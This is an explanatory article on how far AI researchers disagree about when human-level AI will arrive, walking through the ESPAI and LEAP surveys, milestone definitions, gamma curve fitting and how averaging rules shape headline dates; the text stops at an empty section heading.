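# How far AI researchers disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, and what the disagreement implies

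## What the surveys ask and how each answer is recorded

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do all the work that people do. No established method exists for making these forecasts well, so policymakers and journalists often ask the people who build the technology. Some AI researchers expect the milestone within a few years, some put it centuries away, and some write "never". Press coverage usually reduces these answers to a single year.

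Much of the evidence on how far researchers disagree comes from two surveys. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) collects one set of answers from many researchers each time it runs. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same few hundred people about once a month.

### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes recruitment for the 2023 round. The researchers listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, all from NeurIPS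 and ICML.

Of the people invited, 85% did not answer the survey, so those who did could easily be unrepresentative. To limit this, the organisers offered each respondent $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Most of the traits they checked had no clear link to a person's forecasts, which is somewhat reassuring, but this check cannot detect people who declined to answer because of their opinions.

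Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive. Most ESPAI respondents are experts in the sense that they know how AI systems work, but they have no special practice in forecasting them.

The 2023 round is the latest with published results and a detailed description from AI Impacts. In October 2025, its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

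The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, started LEAP in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three monthly rounds, or waves. The group consists of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. It is broader than ESPAI's, so a gap between the two surveys' results may only reflect whom each one asked. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier forecasting tournaments were unusually accurate.

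LEAP also requires more work from its panelists than ESPAI does. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each wave, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for the whole of ESPAI in 2023. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation in three waves. The institute pays experts about $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy. It can award these prizes because it sets out in advance how it will determine what happened. ESPAI respondents get $50 regardless of how much care they take.

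The main reason for keeping a panel is to see whether people change their minds. When ESPAI's results move between rounds, researchers may have revised their views, or different researchers may have answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, says that repeatedly questioning one panel may help separate real changes of view from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when it repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both waves, so the institute could compare each person's new answer with their old one. However, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by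 4% between the second and the third.

### What counts as human-level AI

ESPAI has two milestones for human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, with no human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people.

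Both definitions are hard to meet. HLMI has not arrived if people can still do even one task better or more cheaply than machines. The organisers allow one kind of exception, telling respondents to ignore aspects of work where "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as serving on a jury.

Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Suppose that in 2040 machines could teach, operate on patients and repair roofs better and more cheaply than any human worker, but licensing laws and wary customers kept people in all three jobs. Under the ESPAI definitions, those jobs would still count as automatable in 2040. Grace and colleagues count a narrower task, such as folding laundry, as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The HLMI and FAOL questions have only the short instruction. A respondent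 who skims it and pictures the year when jobs disappear will probably give too late a date.

Respondents put HLMI and FAOL many decades apart, although tasks and occupations sound like two descriptions of the same work. Individual respondents did not contradict themselves, because different people answered each question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. In 2023 the organisers used 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The HLMI group was also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", an instruction the FAOL group did not receive. Before the FAOL question, that group alone had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated.

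LEAP uses a third milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined more narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The eighth wave asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they expected this agreement if it came. It did not ask directly when AGI would exist. A LEAP date for AGI and an ESPAI date for HLMI are therefore forecasts of different events, and the difference between them does not measure a change of opinion.

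### From three numbers to a curve

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, rather than a single date. The organisers randomly assign half the respondents to each of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say how many years it will take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that the event will happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the periods are 10, 20 and 40 years, because of a mistake in an early survey that Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.

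Take an invented respondent in 2023 who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Here is how this person would answer in each format, with straight lines between the three points to fill the gaps:

| Format | In the question | The respondent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20, 40 years | about 23%, 50% and 77% |

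Both rows describe the same belief, so perfectly consistent people would give equivalent answers in either format. In practice, the fixed-years format produces later dates.

The respondent's belief can be drawn as a line on a chart, with calendar years along the bottom and probability from 0 to 100% up the side. The line starts at zero in 2023 and passes 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. It is a cumulative curve, which means its height in any year is the respondent's probability that HLMI has arrived by then. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

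The line is steepest where the person thinks the event is most likely to fall. Our respondent puts 40 percentage points between 2028 and 2043, or about 2.7 points a year. The next 40 points are spread from 2043 to 2073, or about 1.3 points a year, so the line flattens. The last 10% covers every date after 2073 and the possibility that HLMI never comes. Because three answers don't determine the rest of the line, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers before averaging across people.

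The 2023 round produced 17,793 answers to questions about milestones. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of them because the stated probability of having reached the milestone fell over time, which is impossible. Another 568 were incomplete. When someone typed "2033" in a box that asked for a number of years, the organisers changed it to 10.

They recorded the answer "never" as 100,000,000 years, and the exact number made no difference to their results. In 2022 they had used the longest time that any other respondent gave. A respondent who writes 30 years for a 10% chance and "never" for a 90% chance thinks HLMI is possible but will never become 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, nobody can write "never". The closest answer is 0% at 40 years, which someone who firmly expects HLMI in 2100 would also write.

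### Medians, percentiles and the middle half

With thousands of curves in hand, one needs a way to describe them briefly. Suppose nine researchers each say how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and we line up their answers from shortest to longest:

4, 7, 12, 15, 20, 35, 60, 150, never

The median is the answer in the middle of the row, here 20 years. The 25th percentile is the answer a quarter of the way along, 12 years, and the 75th percentile is the answer three quarters of the way along, 60 years. The interquartile range runs from 12 to 60 years and holds the middle half of the answers.

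The median and interquartile range suit forecasts of this kind because extreme answers hardly affect them. If the ninth researcher changed "never" to 200 years, neither would change. An ordinary average would be distorted. With "never" recorded as 100,000,000 years, the average of the nine answers is about 11 million years, which none of the researchers believes. The drawback of the interquartile range is that it leaves out half the group. A range of "12 to 60 years" doesn't show that one researcher said 4 and another said "never".

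Percentiles can also describe a single person's curve. Our invented respondent's median is 2043, where the curve crosses 50%. Joining the points with straight lines puts the 25th percentile around 2034 and the 75th around 2062, an interquartile range of nearly thirty years. When the institute asks LEAP panelists about a quantity, they usually report their own 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles directly.

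### Two meanings of "spread"

A statement such as "forecasts range from 12 to 60 years" is therefore ambiguous. It may describe disagreement between experts, meaning how far apart their forecasts are, or uncertainty within an expert, meaning how wide one person's own range of dates is. Nine researchers could all hold the same very wide curve and not disagree at all, or each could be certain of a different year.

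Disagreement between experts is easy to confuse with each expert's own uncertainty, because the numbers can be almost identical. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The experts' medians had an interquartile range of 9% to 30%, which measures the disagreement between them. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less as their central estimate, and a quarter gave more than 30%. The institute also measured uncertainty within each expert's forecast, using the range each one gave. The median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%.

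Statisticians can split the total into these two parts. They measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If expert $i$ has a forecast with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and every expert counts equally, then

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i$$

The first term is each expert's own uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Say one researcher expects HLMI in 10 years and another in 30, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. Each has a variance of 25, so the first term is 25. Their means are each 10 years from the joint mean of 20, so the second term is 100. Disagreement therefore makes up 80% of the total variance of 125.

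For the question on work hours, Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the variance to uncertainty within experts and 47% to disagreement between them. Across all the LEAP questions that let panelists express uncertainty, the split was 49% within experts and 51% between them. These shares depend on the shape the institute assumes for each expert's forecast, especially at the extremes. They also come from questions about quantities such as work hours and test scores, so the split for HLMI dates could be quite different.

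Charts of ESPAI results often show another range, the 95% confidence interval around the averaged curve. It measures how precisely the survey estimates the average view, and it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample rather than to convergence in the forecasts.

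## How far apart the individual answers are

The disagreement is easiest to see in respondents' individual answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. AI Impacts has published these answers, anonymised, for the 2023 round of ESPAI, the latest round for which such data are available. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of the answers to each question. The range from the 15th to the 85th percentile covers the middle 70% of answers, so it is wider than the interquartile range, but it still leaves out the earliest 15% and the latest 15%.

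### The raw answers

These are the answers in the fixed-probabilities format, counted in years from 2023:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% likely | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| HLMI, 50% likely | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| HLMI, 90% likely | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| FAOL, 10% likely | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| FAOL, 50% likely | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
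| FAOL, 90% likely | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

The middle 70% of respondents gave dates between 2030 and 2073 for an even chance of HLMI, and between 2043 and 2223 for an even chance of FAOL. The two milestones are so similar that wording probably accounts for much of the gap between them. But even within a row of the table, where everyone answered the same question, the figure at the 85th percentile is about 7 to 14 times the figure at the 15th.

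The invented respondent in the previous section, who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, gave the median answer to each HLMI question. Many real respondents gave answers far from these. Their answers at 10% and 90% are evidence of firmer disagreement than a wide range of 50% dates, which could mean that everyone is very unsure and picks a central year almost at random. At least 15% of respondents thought HLMI would be 90% likely within 15 years, by 2038. At least 15% thought it would take 20 years or more, until at least 2043, to become even 10% likely. So about one respondent in seven thought HLMI would almost certainly exist by 2040, and about as many thought it almost certainly would not.

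The two ends of the group are further apart on FAOL. At least 15% of the group thought FAOL would be 90% likely by 2058, and at least 15% thought it would not be even 10% likely until 2123 or later.

In the fixed-years format, a low number is a late forecast, so the people who expect a long wait are at the 15th percentile:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
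| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

A respondent at the 15th percentile gave HLMI a 4% chance of arriving by 2043, while one at the 85th percentile gave it 75%. The disagreement grows with the horizon, from 50 percentage points for 2033 to 85 points for 2063, partly because most respondents considered 2033 too early.

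Vague milestones can't be the main reason that researchers disagree. Two people could easily imagine different things when asked about "every task", but Adamczewski reports similar disagreement about a single familiar job. When respondents gave the probability that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median was 50%, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ran from 10% to 98%. The range for HLMI at 40 years was about as wide, and the median was also 50%.

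Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, with equal weight, to show the range of opinion on full automation in general. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He drew only the middle half because a band that held 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

### Why ratios suit these answers better than differences

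In the same data, the average number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000, probably because a few people answered "never." About half of the 774 people who answered on FAOL, or roughly 387, used the fixed-probabilities format. If we count each "never" as 100,000,000 years, one such answer adds about 258,000 years to the average of a group that size, and three would produce an average close to 784,000. The averages for the 10% and 90% questions, about 508,000 and 1,010,000 years, would fit two and four "never" answers.

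For HLMI, the average answer to the 90% question is similar, at 457,000 years, which is consistent with about four "never" answers among some 857 people. The average answer to the 50% question is 1,310 years, which is too low to include even one "never" counted this way. A single answer of about a million years would account for nearly all of that average.

Even without these extreme answers, the forecasts are skewed, stretching much further above the median than below it. A forecast can't be less than zero years, but it has no upper limit. For HLMI, the 15th-percentile forecast is 13 years below the median, and the 85th-percentile forecast is 30 years above it.

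Measured as ratios, the same answers are close to symmetric. The median of 20 years is 2.9 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile is 2.5 times the median. For FAOL the two ratios are 3.5 and 2.9. This is what we'd see if the logarithms of the answers were spread roughly evenly around their middle, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal multiples of the original number:

$$\log 20 - \log 7 = \log\left(\tfrac{20}{7}\right) \approx \log 2.9, \qquad \log 50 - \log 20 = \log 2.5$$

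Ratios also make sense given how people might arrive at a date. If two researchers agree on how much work remains before HLMI, but one expects progress to be three times as fast, their forecasts of the time remaining will differ by a factor of three, whether the shorter one is 5 years or 50. A ten-year difference is large between forecasts of 5 and 15 years but trivial between forecasts of 205 and 215.

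The middle 70% of answers span 43 years for HLMI and 180 years for FAOL, so disagreement about FAOL seems about four times as large when measured in years. As a ratio, the longest wait in that range is about seven times the shortest for HLMI and ten times the shortest for FAOL. People who answered the FAOL question gave much later dates, but they disagreed only a little more relative to how far away those dates were.

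Ratios have their own drawback, because they depend on the year one counts from. In 2023, the dates 2030 and 2073 were 7 and 50 years away. By 2026 they were 4 and 47 years away, so the ratio between them had risen from 7 to almost 12 without anyone changing their mind. The ratios above therefore describe the respondents' views in October 2023, and comparing them with ratios from surveys that ask about fixed calendar years requires care.

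### Lopsided for HLMI, in two clusters for FAOL

Percentiles can hide the shape of a group's answers. The median could be 50% because everyone says 50%, or because half say 0% and half say 100%. To look for such patterns, Adamczewski took the curve fitted to each person's answers, read off its height in a given year, and plotted how many people were at each height.

A large majority of respondents give FAOL a very low probability by 2040 or 2060, and a smaller number are scattered up to high probabilities. This pattern is already visible in the raw answers, where the median probability of FAOL within 20 years is 2% but the average is 12%, because a minority give much higher probabilities. For 2080 and 2100, respondents form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Adamczewski calls opinion at this point "extremely polarised". Most respondents are close to certain that FAOL will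 have happened by 2500, but a substantial minority are not.

The HLMI forecasts are lopsided in the same way but less so, and in no year did Adamczewski see two strongly separated clusters.

The clusters are weaker evidence than they seem for two camps of researchers, one that expects FAOL this century and one that doesn't. Suppose nine researchers had evenly spaced dates for FAOL, from 2050 to 2130 at ten-year intervals, and each was sure of their date to within three years. If they were all asked for the probability of FAOL by 2095, the five with dates up to 2090 would answer about 100%, and the other four would answer about 0%. Nobody would be in between, even though their dates have no gap in the middle. If each of them were instead unsure by fifty years either way, their answers would be spread out between the extremes.

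So two clusters can appear whenever disagreement between experts is large compared with each expert's own uncertainty. This appears to be the case for a large part of the group on FAOL in 2080 and 2100.

Curve-fitting may exaggerate the clusters somewhat. The ESPAI organisers used a type of curve that cannot always pass through all three of a person's answers, and it sometimes misses one badly. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves. At least half of those who gave a probability for FAOL within 10 years wrote 0%, and more than a quarter wrote 100% for the automation of retail sales within 50 years. However, people who write "0%" may only mean "very unlikely".

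### How many researchers say "never"

The share of experts who think human-level AI will never arrive is hard to establish, because survey results depend heavily on how respondents are allowed to answer "never".

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that explicitly let people answer "never". The poll invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Like ESPAI, the poll called its milestone "high-level machine intelligence", but its version was easier to meet because a machine only had to match an ordinary person in most jobs. For each of three probabilities, respondents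 either picked a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

Only two people (1.2%) came close to calling the milestone impossible, saying its probability would never reach 10%. Seven (4.1%) said it would never reach 50%, and 28 (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%. The share who say "never" therefore depends heavily on which probability is used. Most of the 28 did not say "never" at 50%, so they seem to have thought the milestone at least as likely as not to arrive one day.

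Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, which makes the group's forecasts look earlier than they were. This hardly matters for the 50% question. For the 90% question, the published median of 2075 covers only the roughly 142 people who named a year. If the 28 who answered "never" were counted as later than everyone else, the median would fall about 60% of the way through the named years, sorted from earliest to latest, and so would probably be later than 2075. Even with the "never" answers excluded, late answers pulled the mean well above the median. For a 50% chance, the median year was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could name years as late as 5000 but no earlier than 2012.

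Some respondents' forecasts seem inconsistent with their answers to another question in the same poll, which is a reason to distrust any single count. Asked which research approaches might contribute to the milestone, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 2 said that the probability would never reach 10%, so most of those 30 apparently gave a year for a milestone that they had said no method would help bring about. They may have read the option as a comment on current methods, or answered quickly.

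An older poll produced a much higher figure. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attended by many prominent AI researchers, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years", according to results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers. This question is more demanding than one about jobs, since someone might believe a machine could do any work but doubt that it could simulate every aspect of a mind. Voters also had only five options and could not give a probability.

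In ESPAI, by contrast, very few people in the fixed-probabilities format seem to have written "never". By the rough count above, about 1% did so for a 90% chance of FAOL, and about half a percent for HLMI. Part of the fall since 2012 may be a change of opinion after a decade of rapid progress. But ESPAI respondents had to type "never" into a box that asked for a number of years, which takes more effort than ticking it. Some sceptics may have entered a very large number instead. At least 15% gave 500 years or more for a 90% chance of FAOL, which for practical purposes is not very different from "never".

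The fixed-years format produces far more answers that look like "never". At least 15% of those who used it gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 0% chance within 50 years, although some of them may expect it later. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years, the 15th percentile was 10%, so fewer people gave it a 0% chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem with its two-part question about AGI in LEAP's eighth wave. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100, never arriving, or arriving without the panel agreeing that it has. Panelists gave their dates on the assumption that the agreement comes before 2100, so the answers include no "never" and no date after 2100. This cleanly separates whether AGI will arrive from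 when, but quoting only the dates makes the panel look more confident and more united than it is.

### What selection does to the spread

Some groups of experts agree far more closely than the ESPAI respondents do. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The attendees were leading figures in AI safety and in work on other risks to humanity's survival, and 59 of them allowed their answers to be published. The median was 2033, the interquartile range was 2031 to 2036, and all 59 answers fell between 2027 and 2045.

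The latest date in the group is 2045. In the format that produces earlier dates, the median ESPAI respondent gave an even chance of HLMI by 2043, only two years earlier. About half of the ESPAI respondents would therefore have given a date of about 2045 or later for an even chance.

Different milestones and survey dates explain part of the difference. The attendees defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whereas HLMI and FAOL require machines to be better than humans at everything. The attendees also answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents and had seen more of what AI systems could do. But neither factor is likely to explain why none of the attendees gave a late date.

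A more important reason is who attends such a meeting. Someone who expects AGI in 200 years has little reason to spend a career preparing for it, and is unlikely to become a leader in the field or be invited. The nine invented researchers in the previous section gave answers from 4 years to "never", with a median of 20 years and an interquartile range of 12 to 60. If only those who expect HLMI within 20 years found the risks urgent enough to work on, five would remain, with answers of 4, 7, 12, 15 and 20 years. The median would fall to 12 years and the interquartile range would shrink to 7 to 15, even though none of the nine had changed their mind.

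This kind of selection makes a group's forecasts earlier and makes the group look more certain, which misleads readers who take agreement as a sign of knowledge. The attendees may still be right. They have probably thought about the question much more than the typical ESPAI respondent, and some could have joined the field because they understood the evidence early. But their agreement adds little support for their dates, since people who disagreed would mostly not have attended.

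Selection does not always have this effect. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants in the two conferences on artificial general intelligence as committed to the view that AI research should return to that goal. Their median answer was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors, but their answers were no closer together. The standard deviation was 144 years among the conference participants and 110 years among the most-cited authors. These figures are sensitive to outliers, and a single answer around the year 3300 would be enough to produce the larger one. Wide disagreement among the enthusiasts is still plausible, because someone can want to build general intelligence without believing that it is close, while it is harder to treat a risk as urgent and believe that it is centuries away.

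ESPAI's sample is also selected. It covers people who publish at leading AI venues and who chose to respond, and both factors could be related to how soon they expect AI to succeed. But the survey doesn't select people for their opinions about the future, so its spread is a better guide to disagreement among AI researchers in general.

### How much researchers think they disagree

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount", and 10% said "a lot".

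These answers are hard to reconcile with the forecasts. If the typical researcher gave the median answer of 20 years, then at least 15% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities format put an even chance of HLMI about a third of that time away or less, and at least another 15% put it 50 years away or more. So roughly 30% differed from the median by a factor of 2.5 or more, three times the share who thought they disagreed "a lot".

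This may be partly because the question didn't say how many years counted as "a lot". A respondent who says 50 years but is very unsure could reasonably regard 20 years as only moderately different. Many respondents also probably didn't know what their colleagues thought. Few had considered the timing of human-level AI in any depth, and AI researchers can work together for years without comparing forecasts. They may assume that others' views are close to their own. A journalist who asks one researcher what "the field" expects could then get a sincere answer that is mostly that researcher's own forecast.

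## How thousands of answers become one date

The best-known result of the 2023 ESPAI is its forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. To get that date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves year by year, and found the year in which the average reaches 50%. The same steps give 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Each step involves a choice, and the choice that looks most questionable affects the result least.

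### From three points to a curve

The organisers need whole curves because the two question formats produce answers about different points. With a curve for each person, they can estimate what everyone would say about 2047. They can also compare survey rounds, even though "within 10 years" meant 2032 to someone who answered in 2022 and 2033 to someone who answered in 2023.

ESPAI uses gamma curves, a standard family in statistics for describing waiting times. Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, never falls, and approaches 100%. Two numbers fix its form. The scale $\theta$ stretches or compresses the curve in time, and the shape $k$ determines how long it stays low before it climbs. The probability that the milestone has arrived within $t$ years is

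$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t s^{k-1} e^{-s/\theta}\, ds$$

where $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve approach exactly 100%. If the respondent's three answers are the probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ at the times $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the organisers choose the $k$ and $\theta$ that make the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3} \big(p_j - F(t_j)\big)^2$$

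The invented respondent from earlier put HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The curve with $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 16.9$ years fits these answers closely, giving 10.2%, 50% and 88.4%.

Other people's answers are harder to fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Suppose someone answers 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. That implies at least a 10% chance that HLMI will never come, but every gamma curve approaches 100%, so none can represent that view. The best-fitting curve passes close to the answers at 10% and 50% but does not reflect the "never", and gives HLMI about a 99% chance of arriving within a century.

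Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. In the worst fits, the curve matches two answers almost exactly and badly misses the third, which is always the one at 10% or 90%. One of these fits, mentioned earlier, turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%, which changes the odds by a factor of 777.

He blames the use of squared gaps, which treat an error of ten percentage points as equally serious wherever it occurs. Moving someone from 50% to 60% is a modest change of opinion. Moving them from 90% to 99.98% removes nearly all of their doubt. Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

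$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3} \Big[p_j \log F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\log\big(1-F(t_j)\big)\Big]$$

By this measure, the move from 90% to 99.98% adds about 26 times as large a penalty as the move from 50% to 60%.

These poor fits hardly affect the headline date. Adamczewski refitted the answers using log loss, then other standard families of curves, and finally flexible curves he designed to pass through all three points exactly. The averaged forecast barely changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why, although most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with.

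Simple arithmetic probably explains much of it. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. But an error that is large in odds can be small in percentage points, and the average is taken over percentage points. If 15% of respondents' curves were ten points too high in some year and the rest were accurate, the average for that year would be only 1.5 points too high.

### Averaging the curves

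To see what averaging does, imagine three researchers whose forecasts are all gamma curves. Ana expects HLMI in 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 5 years. Ben's mean is 20 years and his standard deviation is 10. Carla's mean is 60 years and her standard deviation is 20. Their probabilities that HLMI has arrived are as follows:

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
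| 5 | 14% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 57% | 14% | 0% | 24% |
| 20 | 96% | 57% | 0.4% | 51% |
| 40 | 100% | 96% | 15% | 70% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 85% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 95% |

The last column crosses 50% after about 19.5 years, so a survey of these three people would report that date. It is close to Ben's 50% date of 18 years, but far from Ana's 9 and Carla's 58. The average at the 20-year mark is 51%, even though only Ben is undecided about whether HLMI will have arrived by then. Ana is almost sure that it will have, and Carla is almost sure that it won't.

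Similarly, 2047 is the year by which respondents give HLMI a 50% chance on average. This average does not establish that a typical researcher holds the view suggested by a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047."

If Carla instead decides that HLMI will never come, her column becomes 0% throughout. The average still crosses 50% after about 19.5 years, because her original forecast added almost nothing to it by then. But the average levels off at 67% and never reaches 80%, because one forecast in three stays at 0%.

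People who expect a milestone very late have little influence on the lower part of an averaged curve but a lot on the upper part. This matters most for FAOL, where the averaged curve reaches 20% in 2051 but 80% only in 2843, by Adamczewski's calculation. The 2843 date mostly reflects a minority whose curves stay low for hundreds of years, not a widespread view among researchers about the 29th century.

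### Mean, median and odds

All the published ESPAI rounds use a linear pool, which is the plain average of people's probabilities. Other rules can give quite different results from the same answers. If three experts put the probability of a milestone by some year at 1%, 30% and 90%, their mean is about 40% and their median is 30%.

Another method, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 30/70 and 90/10. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives the group's odds:

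$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{30}{70} \times \frac{90}{10}} \approx 0.34$$

Odds of 0.34 correspond to a probability of 0.34/1.34, or 25%.

The reason for working with odds is that the mean takes almost no notice of how extreme a low answer is. Someone who says 0.1% instead of 1% considers the milestone about ten times less likely. Here is what happens to each rule as the lowest of the three answers falls:

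| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 0%, 30%, 90% | 40% | 30% | 0% |

In the last row, a single answer of 0% overrides every answer below 100%, because its odds are zero and make the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has the opposite effect because its odds are infinite. If the answers include both, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined.

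This makes the method unusable on ESPAI data as they stand. Adamczewski reports that in nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many people typed those numbers themselves. Computer rounding also adds a bias. A computer can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds the equally extreme probability near 100% to exactly 100%, so very confident "yes" answers would override the group more often than equally confident "no" answers.

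One remedy is to cap the extremes, for example by treating answers below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. But the result then depends heavily on the caps, and the data provide no basis for choosing them. Adamczewski considered this too subjective for a headline figure, though he used it to show what the plain mean leaves out. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%.

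Likewise, raising the 1% answer from the three experts above to 10% lifts their geometric mean of odds from 25% to 43%, close to their plain mean of 40%. In effect, the plain mean treats a researcher who says 0.1% much like one who says 10%. That is sensible if people type extreme numbers carelessly, but it discards information if they mean them. This approach is also odd for a survey that asked half its respondents for the years at which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

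The median has neither problem, but it discards a different kind of information. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, Ben's probability is always the middle one, so the median curve is simply Ben's. The two rules give these dates for the group, in years from now:

| Rule | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 19.5 | 53 |
| Median | 11.5 | 18 | 28 |

The mean and the median give almost the same 50% date, but the gap between the 20% and 80% dates is about 44 years under the mean and 16 under the median, because the median isn't affected by how far away Ana and Carla are. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every ESPAI milestone he plotted. The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it always gives the more confident forecast. Someone who reads a median curve as the group's uncertainty will underestimate how much the group disagrees.

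### What the choices do to the published dates

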